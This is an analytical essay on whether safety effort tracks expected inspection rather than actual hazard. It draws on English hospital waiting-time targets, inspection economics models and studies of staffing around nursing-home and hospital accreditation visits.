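# When safety effort tracks expected scrutiny rather than actual risk

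## What it means for safety effort to follow scrutiny

In March 2003 Britain's Department of Health measured waiting times in England's accident and emergency departments for one week, and told the hospitals beforehand which week. In a British Medical Association survey of 95 consultants, the share of departments meeting the official target was 55% the week before, 85% during the measured week and 63% the week after, according to *Hospitals hit waiting target* (Laurance, 2003).

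Organizations that outsiders inspect often put staff, money and attention where and when they expect a check, even though the danger may lie elsewhere or come at another time. Researchers have looked for this pattern in hospitals, nursing homes, banks, air-pollution control and computer security, and people now ask whether the companies that build the most capable AI models show it too.

Hazard is the expected harm from an activity, or the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. Most people would consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death a bigger hazard than a one-in-a-hundred chance of a rash. Safety effort is whatever an organization puts into reducing hazard, including staff, money and time. It also includes restraint, as when a surgeon declines to operate or a factory runs its line more slowly. Safety effort doesn't always reduce hazard. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work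 versus the safety of work*, distinguish what an organization does to manage safety from the actual prevention of injury. They argue that evidence of the activity usually takes the place of evidence of prevention, because prevention is so hard to measure.

Scrutiny is examination by anyone outside the team doing the work who can impose negative consequences on the team, such as a regulator, auditor, certifier, customer or newspaper. An inspection examines the work itself, usually on the premises, while an audit checks records, accounts or procedures. Certification is an examiner's statement that a product or organization meets a written standard, often based on an inspection or audit. For example, American nursing homes need federal certification to collect public insurance money, and to keep that certification they must admit state inspectors, who arrive unannounced about once a year (Gandhi,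 Olenski and Shi, *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, 2026). An organization's inspection risk is its own estimate of the chance that it will be examined in a given period or on a given matter.

### A test with two halves

Safety effort follows scrutiny if it changes when expected scrutiny changes and the hazard stays the same, and it follows hazard if it changes when the hazard changes and expected scrutiny stays the same.

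The monitoring week comes close to a clean trial of the scrutiny half. Long waits endanger emergency patients, so staffing up to shorten them counts as safety effort. There is no obvious reason why people who arrived in the last week of March should have been in more danger than those who arrived a week earlier. The ministry had started counting, though, and most departments responded. Munro, Mason and Nicholl, in *Effectiveness of measures to reduce emergency department waiting times*, wrote to every emergency department in England and heard back from 111 of 198. Of these, 39% had added senior doctor hours, 37% had given somebody the job of watching the four-hour clock, and 29% had added nursing hours. In 32% nobody had changed anything. The British Medical Association was openly critical of the exercise, which might make one wary of its survey, but its numbers land in the same place: HSJ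 (2003), a health-management magazine, gave 72% as the share of departments that made exceptional arrangements. (It also gave 65%, where Laurance gave 63%, for departments on target the week after.)

The third of departments that changed nothing did not necessarily follow hazard. They may have been well run all year, or short of money, or indifferent. To find out, one would have to see what they did when danger rose but scrutiny did not, which is rare because the two tend to rise together. St George's, a London hospital trust, comes close to such a case. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in the English health service, describes how the trust twice reported its own failures after bad runs in its heart and lung transplant programme. It then suspended the transplants before the government withdrew its status as a designated centre. The suspension looks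 like effort following hazard, but a run of deaths that alarms surgeons will also alarm ministers, and an outsider cannot easily tell whose alarm prompted it.

An organization's safety effort can respond to both risk and scrutiny. A hospital may bring in nurses when influenza fills the wards and a few more when inspectors are due. It is therefore more useful to ask how strongly effort responds to each than whether it responds at all. Bevan and Hood sort health-care providers by motive into four types. "Saints" disclose their own shortcomings, "honest triers" neither volunteer failures nor hide them, "reactive gamers" share the government's goals but game its targets when they have reason and opportunity, and "rational maniacs" share none of the goals and manipulate data to conceal what they do. In the studies they review, between 7% and 33% of organizations had gamed in some way. They decline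 to estimate the true mix because nobody had audited the figures systematically and most of the evidence came to light by accident. They also suspect that the mix changes over time, as managers who don't game the targets learn that this puts them at a disadvantage.

### Fraud, Goodhart's law and other relatives

Several better-known ideas overlap with this pattern, and each also covers cases that fall outside it.

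Fraud differs from effort that follows scrutiny because it changes the record without changing the work. English ambulance services had a target of reaching the most urgent calls within eight minutes. According to an official inquiry that Bevan and Hood cite, a third of the services had "corrected" their response times. A chart of the times in such a service showed a spike at eight minutes, where an honest record would tail off, which strongly suggests that somebody had entered arrivals in the ninth minute as arrivals in the eighth. No extra ambulance went out, so effort had not followed scrutiny. The agency nurses of March 2003, by contrast, did treat patients. Fraud and real effort can occur in the same place. A third of the consultants in the association's survey did not believe the published figures for their own department.

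Goodhart's law is about measures. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody leans on them for control; *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, quotes his wording. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), on audit in British universities. *Embedded Agency* also passes on a list of four mechanisms from Manheim and Garrabrant (2018):

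- regressional: choosing the highest scorers also means choosing the luckiest;
- extremal: a link that holds over the ordinary range fails at the far end of it;
- causal: pushing up a number that merely accompanies the goal leaves the goal where it was;
- adversarial: people with aims of their own exploit the measure.

Of the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, only the adversarial one requires someone to be responding to an examiner, and it overlaps most with the pattern of safety effort following scrutiny. AI benchmarks show the law without the pattern. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes how a benchmark loses its meaning when developers train a model on public data that happens to contain the test questions. The score rises even if the model's ability does not, but nobody has shifted safety effort because they expected an inspection. A workshop that clears its fire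 exits whenever an inspector is due shows the pattern without the law, because there is no measure to distort.

People also behave better simply because someone is watching. The standard example is a set of studies that began in the 1920s at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant near Chicago. In the usual telling, workers' output rose almost whatever the researchers changed, apparently because the researchers were paying attention to them, though later analysts have doubted how large the effect was. The researchers were not there to penalize anyone, and the reported gains were in production rather than safety. Such an effect also requires an observer in the room, or at least the belief in one, whereas nursing homes start to raise their effort months before inspectors arrive.

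In regulatory capture, the fault lies with the examiner, because the regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. Something similar happened in Soviet industry. The officials who supervised factories depended on the same production figures as the factory managers, and so, according to Bevan and Hood's summary of the older literature, they knowingly overlooked gaming and sometimes encouraged it. A manager with a supervisor like that has little need to prepare for a check. Effort follows scrutiny only where the examiner might find a problem and act on it, so a fully captured regulator would make the pattern disappear, but that would not be an improvement.

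Effort that follows scrutiny is hardest to distinguish from what sociologists call decoupling. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many organizations adopt departments, policies and job titles because society expects them to, then let daily work diverge from that formal structure. In their account, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore cure rates, and schools turn out students but play down measures of what the students learned. Meyer and Rowan call the confidence that sustains such organizations "in no way fraudulent", and think it may even draw the best work out of people. In a decoupled school, a teacher teaches as she thinks best, whatever the official curriculum says. She does so all year, whether or not there is an inspection, so her effort does not follow scrutiny. Meyer and Rowan expect such organizations to keep inspection to a minimum and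 make what remains ceremonial. The A&E departments of 2003, by contrast, knew the date of their scrutiny in advance and faced a penalty for failure.

Michael Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) applied the idea of ceremony to auditing, which had spread since the early 1980s from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Strathern noticed something similar in universities, where the audit examined the institution's provision for education more than the education itself. Critics complained that Power had no mechanism to explain why such effects persist. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he answers with a later model of how the audit trail itself shapes organizations. Ritual becomes a case of safety effort following scrutiny when it takes effort away from other work. If a nurse leaves the ward to write up procedures because an audit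 is coming, the audit has moved safety effort away from the ward.

### Three cases that strain the definition

Safety effort that follows scrutiny can still do good, and often does. If a clinic brings in an extra doctor on inspection day and patients get better care, the definition still applies, because it concerns what prompts the effort, not whether the effort helps. Munro and colleagues found that the more measures a department took for the monitoring week, the more its waiting times improved, and that the number of measures mattered more than which ones. Gandhi and colleagues estimate, with a model built on nursing-home records, that the threat of inspection saves 886 lives a year. When the Conservative politician Liam Fox told the House of Commons that the monitoring week had been a charade, the health minister David Lammy answered, according to Hansard (2003), the official record of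 debates, "The milestone focuses minds." He had a point, but the objection is to what happened in other weeks and to other patients. *Hospitals take short term measures to meet targets* (Mayor, 2003) reported early results from the association's survey, in which 60% of consultants thought that the push to meet targets distorted clinical priorities. Their most common worry was that staff hurried minor cases through while sicker people waited. In 14% of the replies, the hospital had cancelled routine surgery to free beds.

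Effort that follows scrutiny can still go to the greatest danger if examiners happen to look there. The ambulance target covered immediately life-threatening calls, which are among the most important an ambulance service handles. Bevan and Hood report that the target, to reach 75% of such calls within eight minutes, had existed since 1996, yet some services managed only 40% in 1999–2000. The government then made it a key part of the published star ratings for 2002–03, on which managers' jobs could depend, and by the end of that year the worst service reported nearly 70%. Heart attacks had been just as deadly in 1999, so the effort followed scrutiny rather than risk. It went to a real hazard because the ministry had chosen the target well. Some of the gain existed only on paper, given the "corrected" times, but probably not all of it.

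An outsider who saw only the ambulances could not tell whether a service was following its response-time target or the actual risk. The difference shows when the risk changes but the target doesn't, or when the target leaves some people out. There were strong allegations that some services had met the eight-minute target by moving depots from the countryside into towns, where the same number of crews can reach more callers in time. Rural callers then waited longer.

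A firm that can't afford to cover every danger, and so covers what the examiners check, deserves more sympathy. Lack of money explains why it leaves some dangers uncovered, but not which ones. The test is whether the firm would move its money if the examiners changed their list while the budget and the dangers stayed the same. If it would, its effort follows scrutiny, though that need not be a reproach, since passing the inspection may be the only way to stay open. If it would leave the money where it was because the old list also included the worst dangers it could afford to treat, it was following hazard all along. The A&E consultants gave roughly this explanation, that they lacked the money. Donald MacKechnie, who chaired the association's A&E committee, said that departments could reach the target when they had the resources, and a hospital can presumably afford double shifts and agency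 staff for a week but not for a year.

### Four ways an examination can be incomplete

When safety effort follows scrutiny, it does harm to the extent that scrutiny misses part of the hazard. If an examiner saw everything at all times, took her own measurements, was independent of the organization and set penalties in proportion to the danger, the organization would direct its effort at the hazard itself. Real examinations fall short because of when they happen, what they cover, whose figures they use and who chooses the examiner.

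Timing is the easiest gap to study because the calendar doesn't affect the underlying danger. An organization that can guess when it will be measured can make temporary changes to look safer at that moment, which is known as window-dressing. Banks that report their balance sheets on known dates have this opportunity. Under the US Clean Air Act, some air monitors run only one day in six. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air over monitored areas is significantly worse on the days when the monitors are off. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) lists cycles of three, six and twelve days that are still in use. Unannounced visits are harder to predict, but Gandhi and colleagues plot nine American inspection regimes, from mines to New York restaurants, and in all of them the time since the last visit is a good predictor of whether the next is near.

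Making checks unpredictable does not help with what the checks leave out. One large English hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years. That count comes from the hospital's own incident forms, and Bevan and Hood think it is probably too low. The star ratings had the same weakness on a larger scale. A hospital trust could hold the top rating while running a scandalously poor clinical service, and researchers who compared the ratings with the quality of adult intensive care found no relationship.

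Examiners also rely on self-reported measures, which are figures an organization produces about itself. Much of the data behind the star ratings came from the hospitals being rated. In 2004–05 the official figures showed 96% of patients getting through A&E within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. Faulty memory may explain part of the gap. A subtler option is to produce no figure on a bad day. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) devised a way to detect whether local governments skip air monitoring when they expect pollution to get worse, using the governments' own public air-quality alerts as the sign of what they expected. In banking, the self-reported measure is often the bank's own estimate of how risky its assets are.

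Finally, organizations differ in whether they can choose their examiner. A nursing home can't, because the state sends the inspection team. A company that wants a security certificate for software or hardware commonly chooses and pays the laboratory that tests the product. The laboratory then has a reason to keep the company as a customer, and a company that expects one laboratory to be tough can take the product to another.

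## The economics of inspection and effort

An organization can neglect its worst danger without being reckless or dishonest. This can happen simply because it compares what a precaution costs with what it saves, and part of that saving depends on who is likely to inspect.

### When a precaution pays

Suppose that a firm can remove a danger completely by taking a precaution that costs c. If it does nothing, there is a chance h of an accident in the coming year that would do damage D, so the hazard is h·D. The firm itself would bear a share s of the damage. There is also a chance p, the inspection risk, that an inspector visits during the year. She always notices a missing precaution, and the firm then pays a penalty F. A firm that looks only to its own costs takes the precaution if

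pF + s·h·D ≥ c

Society bears all of the damage, so it wants the precaution whenever

h·D ≥ c

The penalty does not appear in the second condition because it only moves money from the firm to the state.

The expected penalty, pF, comes from the economics of crime. *Crime and punishment* (Becker, 1968) treats the probability of catching an offender and the size of the punishment as things the public can choose. The share s comes from the economics of accidents. In Shavell's (1983) *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a firm takes too little care if its victims might not sue or if it owns less than the damage it could do. A firm that could pay $40 million of a billion-dollar loss and expects a lawsuit half the time bears 2% of the harm.

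Now give such a firm two sites and a penalty of $1 million at each.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident without the precaution (h) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Damage from an accident (D) | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Hazard (h·D) | $1 million | $10 million |
| Cost of the precaution (c) | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Inspection risk (p) | 50% | 5% |
| Expected penalty (pF) | $500,000 | $50,000 |
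| Expected harm to the firm itself (s·h·D) | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| What the precaution saves the firm | $520,000 | $250,000 |

The firm protects A because spending $200,000 there saves it $520,000. It neglects B because spending $500,000 there would save it only $250,000. But B is ten times as dangerous. Society would want both precautions, and the one at B is the better value, since each dollar spent there prevents $20 of expected harm, compared with $5 at A. Perhaps A gets more scrutiny because it is closer to the inspector's office, or because people still remember an accident there ten years ago.

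The example also shows how weakly the firm responds to danger. If the chance of an accident at B doubled to 2%, the precaution would save the firm $450,000, and the firm still wouldn't take it. The firm would keep paying for the precaution at A even if the danger there disappeared, because the expected penalty alone is more than twice the cost.

The firm would protect B if the inspection risk there rose to 30%, or if its share of the harm rose to 4.5%. A penalty of $6 million would also work without extra visits, as would dividing the existing visits differently between the sites. The firm needs an inspection risk of only 18% to protect A, so 18 percentage points at A and 30 at B would protect both sites. That total of 48 is less than the 55 that the inspector now uses to protect one.

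To divide them properly, she would have to know the danger and the cost at each site, which the firm usually knows better than she does. Shavell's regulator has this problem. He knows how danger varies across firms but cannot tell which firm is which, so he has to set one standard for all of them. His best choice is the standard that would suit a firm of average danger. The safest firms then take more care than they need to, and the most dangerous take too little, unless fear of lawsuits makes them take more.

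The firm's knowledge is incomplete too, since p is only its own estimate. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a firm that does not know whether its inspector can carry out audits and has to judge from whether audits happen. An inspector who has lost half her staff may keep firms compliant for a while because of her past record, but each month without an audit gives them more reason to suspect that her capacity has fallen.

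Timing can matter even more than the number of visits. Some precautions, such as a sprinkler system, stay in place all year once bought, while others, such as a night guard, can be hired by the day. If the precaution at A is a guard who costs $200,000 a year, he costs about $550 a day. A firm that knows the date of the inspection can hire him for that day, avoid the $1 million penalty and leave the site unguarded for the other 364. On each of those days he would save the firm about $55 in expected harm. English hospitals could hire agency nurses for the monitoring week of 2003 for much the same reason, though presumably few made the calculation explicitly.

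### Publishing the list or keeping it secret

Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, showed that inspectors should keep their plans secret only if there are enough inspectors or the fines are large enough.

Suppose ten police patrols each cover one mile of a 100-mile road. Speeding is worth $20 a mile to a driver, and the fine is $100. If the police keep their positions secret, the driver has a 10% chance of meeting a patrol on any given mile. The expected fine is $10 a mile, which is less than $20, so he speeds on all 100 miles. If the police announce their positions, he slows down on the ten patrolled miles and speeds on the other 90, so announcing is safer. With a $300 fine, the expected fine under secrecy rises to $30 a mile, and he slows down on all 100 miles. Secrecy is then safer, because he would still speed on the 90 unpatrolled miles if the police announced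 their positions.

In this simple version, announcing is better than secrecy when the fine is large enough to deter a driver who is certain to meet a patrol but too small to deter one who is guessing. Secrecy becomes better at a fine of $200 with ten patrols, or at 20 patrols with a $100 fine.

Lazear also considers a middle option, in which police announce a stretch of road but not where on it the patrols will be. With the $100 fine, they could announce that all ten patrols will be somewhere on a particular 50 miles. A driver there has a 20% chance of meeting a patrol on each mile, so the expected fine is $20, which is just enough to slow him down. This protects 50 miles, instead of the 10 protected by announcing exact positions. The California Highway Patrol did something similar on the July 4 weekend of 2004, by telling television stations it would check for drunk drivers along the 250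 miles of Interstate 80 between San Francisco and Nevada.

Lazear's main interest was in schools, where exam questions correspond to the patrols and everything a student might learn corresponds to the miles of road. How much a teacher should reveal about the exam depends on how hard the students find the material. In one of his numerical examples, there are 100 items to learn and ten questions, and the penalty for a wrong answer is half as bad for the student as the effort of learning the hardest item. If most of the items are hard, students learn an average of 2.5 items when they know the questions in advance and only a quarter of an item when they don't. If most are easy, they learn 7.5 when they know the questions and nearly ten when they don't. Safety regulators face a similar choice when they decide how much of a checklist to publish. If precautions are expensive compared with the fine,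 firms will take some of them when the list is published but almost none when it is secret.

So a firm that does only what is on the list may be behaving as a sensible regulator intended. But in Lazear's model, every mile of road is equally dangerous, while real roads are more dangerous in some places than others. A regulator who can protect only ten miles should pick the ten with the worst bends, and a published list does harm if it directs effort to the straight stretches.

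An agency that wants revenue may keep its inspection targets secret where one that wants compliance would announce them. Suppose a taxpayer can save $20 by cheating on each of 100 deductions, and the tax office can check ten of them and collect $100 for each false claim it finds. If the office announces which ten it will check, the taxpayer reports those honestly and pays $200. If it doesn't, he cheats on all 100 and the office collects $1,000. Lazear points out that secrecy raises more money here but deters nobody. The same could be true of a safety inspectorate funded by its fines.

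*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that police can reduce crime by watching some people closely and ignoring others who are no different. In its example, there are 100 citizens. Half would never commit a crime, and the other half will commit one unless they are certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone has a 50% chance of being checked, so all 50 would-be criminals offend. Suppose instead that half the citizens have brown eyes, eye color is unrelated to crime, and the police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody else. Then only the blue-eyed would-be criminals offend, and the crime rate falls from a half to a quarter.

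Concentrating surveillance works when a little of it deters hardly anyone and a lot deters many. If the first few checks provide most of the deterrence, the police should spread themselves evenly. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that police who want to minimize crime generally need no more than two levels of surveillance, however varied the population.

Eeckhout and colleagues study the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders, where police announced in advance which stretches of highway they would monitor with radar. The police set the schedule at least a month ahead, following a fairly mechanical rotation. A driver had about a 25% chance of passing a radar on an announced stretch and a 1–2% chance elsewhere. In 2001 the radars caught 5.1% of passing vehicles speeding on announced stretches and 7.9% elsewhere, but in the first half of 2003 they caught a larger share on announced stretches, 1.8%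 compared with 1.2%. These raw figures don't adjust for differences between roads or times of day. Using their model, Eeckhout and colleagues estimate that the value of the lives saved by slightly more enforcement would roughly equal its cost.

A crackdown fails if people can easily move out of the group that the police are watching. People can't change their eye color, and Belgian drivers who leave the highway have to take slow country roads with traffic lights. Drunk drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan seem to have been able to avoid the police more easily. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomized experiment there, which covered 183 police stations according to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*. Some stations kept their sobriety checkpoint at the best single location, while others rotated it among three. The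 rotating checkpoints cut nighttime accidents by 17% and nighttime deaths by 25%, while the fixed ones had no significant effect.

Once drivers learn where a fixed checkpoint is, it is effectively an announced one, and Banerjee and colleagues found clear evidence that drivers did learn and adapt. According to the trial's registry entry, Banerjee (2017), the best policy would put half of all checks on roads that had less drunk driving to begin with, presumably because drivers switch to those roads to avoid checkpoints. A company can avoid inspection in the same way if it can move a risky process to an uninspected plant.

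### Work that the examiner cannot measure

In the two-site example, the firm could have afforded to spend on both sites, and it neglected B only because spending there didn't pay. But if the same people look after both sites, attention to one leaves less for the other, so inspecting A can make B more dangerous than it would be with no inspections at all.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides her effort among several tasks for an employer who can measure the results of only some of them. A bonus for the measured tasks makes her work harder and also changes how she divides her effort. Schoolteachers whose pay depends on test scores may drop curiosity and clear writing to teach what the test covers. Factory workers paid by the piece may produce more but stop maintaining the machines.

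Home remodeling is one example. Builders often finish late, and the delays can be miserable for the family living in the house, yet remodeling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this is because a commercial buyer can specify and check quality, whereas a homeowner also wants courtesy, care over details and good advice, which she can't measure. If those things are essential, and the builder can move his hours freely between them and speed, any bonus for speed will lead him to spend all his hours on finishing quickly. The homeowner then does best to pay a flat fee, even though she can measure the delay.

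An inspection with a penalty works like the bonus for speed. Suppose a safety engineer is content to work 40 hours a week for her salary and doesn't much mind how she divides them. Her manager asks her to spend 15 hours on maintenance records and 25 walking around the plant looking for faults nobody has thought to list. Then the company learns that inspectors will grade the records, and it offers her a small bonus for a good grade. In the model, she then spends all 40 hours on the records. A real engineer would probably shift fewer hours to the records, but she would still shift some.

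The right reward for record-keeping depends on how much other work it displaces. Suppose an extra hour on records displaces half an hour of looking for faults, and an hour of looking for faults prevents three times as much harm as an hour on records. The extra hour then gains one unit of safety and loses one and a half, so the right reward is less than zero, and the plant would be safer if nobody graded the records. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula allows for this result and for the opposite. If keeping good records helps the engineer notice faults, the case for rewarding record-keeping is stronger than it would be if that were the engineer's only job.

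As a remedy, they suggest putting the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another. A company could have one team keep the records and earn bonuses, and a second team look for faults on a flat salary. This protects the second team's hours but not its budget, because whoever divides the money between the teams still knows which one the inspectors will grade.

### Fixed dates and surprise visits

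A firm that expects an inspector every January has little reason to work hard in February. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, study how an inspector can keep a firm working hard at all times at the lowest cost. In their model, the firm earns more when the public thinks well of its quality, and the public learns that quality only when an inspector publishes it. Effort has lasting effects, so the firm keeps working hard if, at every moment, the next inspection is likely to come soon enough to make the effort worthwhile.

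Suppose that a firm gives an inspection a year away about 37% of the weight of one today (continuous discounting at 100% a year), partly because it prefers money now and partly because quality may change for other reasons before then. Suppose also that it keeps up its effort only while the next inspection carries at least half the weight of one today. On a fixed schedule, the inspector must come about every eight months to keep the firm from slacking off just after each visit. If a visit is equally likely at every moment, she needs to come only once a year on average. The fixed schedule requires more visits because the firm's motivation rises above the necessary level as each date approaches, while random visits keep it constant.

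Inspectors also want information, and random visits are an inefficient way to get it because some come too soon after the last one to reveal anything new. Varas and colleagues find that regular reviews are best when information is the main aim. When the inspector wants both information and effort, the best policy is a mixture. After an inspection, each firm gets a "holiday", a fixed period with no visits. When it ends, the inspector visits some firms at once and puts the rest into a pool from which she picks at random.

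Restaurant checks are an example of inspection for motivation, since a kitchen is easy to clean for a day, and aircraft checks are an example of inspection for information. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires some checks every 400 to 600 flight hours, because even a careful airline needs to know whether a part has worn out. Many safety inspections serve both purposes, and the right timing depends on whether the danger comes mostly from neglect or from problems nobody has noticed.

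The best timing for inspections also depends on what the work is for. Surprise visits are better when the work mainly prevents breakdowns, as with a guard at a power plant, and scheduled visits are better when it mainly produces breakthroughs, as with an inventor living on a grant. This comparison assumes that an inspection always reveals past idleness and that the punishment is losing the job.

If the guard idles, the plant may break down before the inspector arrives, and then he has no job left to lose. If a neglected plant has a 50% chance of surviving each year, an inspection at the end of the second year finds him still employed 25% of the time. If a coin toss instead decides whether the inspector comes at the end of the first year or the third, the average date is the same, but the chance of finding him still employed rises to about 31% (halfway between 50% and 12.5%). A diligent guard's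 plant keeps running, so either schedule means paying for one visit, and the coin toss deters idling more for the same money. The risk of breakdown makes an idle guard act like an impatient person, because the chance of an earlier punishment worries him more than the chance of a later one reassures him.

For the inventor, by contrast, a fixed date works better than the coin toss. A diligent inventor may finish before the inspector is due, so she doesn't have to make the trip, while an idle one never finishes and always has to face her. If a diligent inventor has a 50% chance of finishing each year, the inspector makes the trip 25% of the time with a date at the end of the second year and 31% of the time with the coin toss. Leaving aside ordinary impatience, both schedules deter idleness equally well because the idle inventor is equally certain of punishment under either.

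The coin toss has a flaw, because a guard who gets through the first year without a visit knows he is safe until the third. The inspector can fix this by making a visit equally likely at every moment. She may still want to leave a gap after each visit if idleness takes time to leave traces, since a second visit the following week would find little. When traces are slow to appear and effort makes only a moderate difference to breakdowns, fixed dates can work better even for a guard. But if he can clear up the traces with a few days of hard work, like a student cramming for an exam, surprise visits are better again. Most safety work is more like the guard's job than the inventor's, and much of it seems to allow cramming, as when nursing homes raise their effort before an expected visit.

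### Conscience, reputation and professional norms

People who run hospitals and power plants arguably have more reasons than speeding motorists to be careful when no one is checking. Many of them would be horrified to hurt anyone, engineers and doctors keep to their professional standards after the inspector leaves, and companies have reputations to protect.

In the two-site example, the precaution at B costs the firm $250,000 more than it saves, and the hazard there is $10 million. The gap would close if the manager valued each dollar of harm to strangers at only two and a half cents of her company's money. For B to stay unprotected, she must be almost indifferent to strangers, unaware of the danger, or unable to persuade the people above her to pay. A well-meaning manager could be in either of the last two positions, which seem more common than the first.

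Most of these models allow for such motives. Lazear includes teachers who would teach part of the material without reward. He finds that the more of them there are, the better it is to keep the exam questions secret, because even a small chance of a check is enough to get the rest taught. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, some firms always comply, whatever the inspector does, and she cannot identify them in advance. Varas and colleagues show that a firm that cares about quality for its own sake behaves like one that finds effort less burdensome. It needs fewer inspections, and fixed inspection dates suit it better.

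Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument depends on people being willing to do some work without a reward. The homeowner can offer a flat fee only because the builder takes some pleasure in his work and will do a certain amount of it well without a bonus. The engineer looks for unlisted faults for the same reason. If nobody did anything without a reward, the unmeasured work would never get done, so a bonus for the measured work could not displace it. A badly aimed inspection therefore does the most damage where people were already doing good work unasked.

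Reputation is a weaker safeguard than conscience because it depends on what outsiders can see. In the model of Varas and colleagues, reputation is the firm's only reason to make an effort, and it works entirely through inspections. If inspectors mostly visit A, a firm that worries about its reputation has even more reason to look after A. Reputation helps at B only if the firm couldn't hide an accident there. If customers would withdraw $25 million of business after an accident, a 1% chance of one adds $250,000 to the firm's expected costs, just enough to make the precaution worthwhile.

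The objection is harder to answer if inspection changes people's motives, because all of these models treat motives as fixed. Inspection may make motives worse, as Bevan and Hood suspected it did among managers in the English health service. It could also improve them, for example if a young engineer first learns from an inspector what a well-kept plant looks like and keeps hers that way for the rest of her career.

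## Effort timed to inspections in hospitals, nursing homes and air monitoring

Testing whether safety effort follows scrutiny requires data from days with and without an inspector present. Inspectors' records cover only inspection days, so researchers have used death records, payrolls and, for air pollution, satellite data.

### Accreditation week in American hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, sends a team without warning every 18 to 36 months. The team watches how staff wash their hands, handle medicines and keep notes, among many other things. A hospital that does badly can face penalties or lose its accreditation, according to Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, an article from Harvard Medical School.

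Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, asked whether patients do better while inspectors are in the building. They compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before or after, using data from 2008 to 2012. Medicare is the federal insurance program that mainly covers older people. The timing of an emergency such as a heart attack doesn't depend on when the Joint Commission inspects a hospital, so the two groups should have been about equally ill, and they were similar in age, diagnosis and treatment.

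In the inspection weeks, 7.03% of patients died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for small differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). On that estimate, there were about 290 fewer deaths among the 245,000 patients who came in during inspection weeks than if they had come in during the surrounding weeks, with a range of about 25 to 540. At major teaching hospitals the death rate fell further, from 6.41% to 5.93%. To test whether chance explained the drop, Barnett and colleagues shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times. The real dates produced a larger drop than 99.5% of the shuffled ones.

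So inspection weeks probably saved lives, but it is unclear how. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in *Clostridium difficile* infections, in deaths after cardiac arrest or in two standard indicators of patient safety, although infections would be expected to fall if staff were merely following the inspectors' checklist. Some of these events may be too rare for a small improvement to show up. Miller reports the researchers' guess that doctors and nurses were simply more alert, but nobody recorded what the doctors did differently. The researchers also suggest that teaching hospitals improved more because they have more staff and prepare more intensively.

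The result is somewhat at odds with the theory that inspection draws effort away from whatever the inspector can't measure. The things inspectors measure barely changed, while survival, which no inspector can observe in a week, improved. Perhaps people can work harder at everything for five days and have to choose between tasks only over a longer period. Jena, a physician and researcher, called the visits "an enormous fire drill" and thought the distraction might well have made care worse.

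### Why nursing homes can see an unannounced inspection coming

A nursing home can time its effort to inspections more easily than a hospital, which may go up to three years between visits. A nursing home's yearly inspection must come within 15 months of the last one, and state agencies are short of staff, so they rarely return much sooner than required. Gandhi and colleagues find that 74% of inspections take place between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. Apart from return visits to check on repairs, the chance of an inspection in any given week is close to zero until about week 35, then climbs steeply.

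Nursing homes have good reason to keep track of inspections. A team of up to five inspectors spends an average of 4.9 days in the home, working from a manual of almost 900 pages and a list of more than 200 possible violations. Their findings count most toward the home's public five-star rating, and a home that leaves problems unfixed for six months can lose its contracts with the public insurance programs.

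Gandhi and colleagues used daily payroll records to find out what homes do the rest of the time. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services has collected these records since 2016, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019). Before then, researchers mostly relied on figures that the homes reported at the annual inspection, which did not cover other weeks.

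Gandhi and colleagues combine nine measures into a single index of effort. Seven come from the payroll, including total hours of care per resident, hours worked by registered nurses and hours worked at weekends. The other two are the shares of residents whom the home does not physically restrain and does not give antipsychotic drugs, which homes sometimes use to keep people quiet. The method, factor analysis, treats each measure as a noisy reading of something nobody can see directly:

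measure = weight × effort + noise

The index weights each measure by how closely it moves with the others, assuming that they move together only because of effort. Total hours get a weight of 0.99, weekend hours 0.89 and registered nurses' hours 0.67. Antipsychotics get 0.29 and physical restraints almost nothing, so the index mostly measures staffing.

Next they compare each home with itself at week 30 of its inspection cycle, after allowing for anything that affected all homes in the same calendar week, such as a bad flu season or a Christmas shortage of nurses. Effort jumps while the inspectors are on site. It stays somewhat high for about 20 weeks, sinks to its lowest level in the middle of the cycle, and climbs again as the next inspection becomes likely. Outside the inspection week, these changes are small, less than a fifth of a standard deviation of a home's ordinary week-to-week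 variation.

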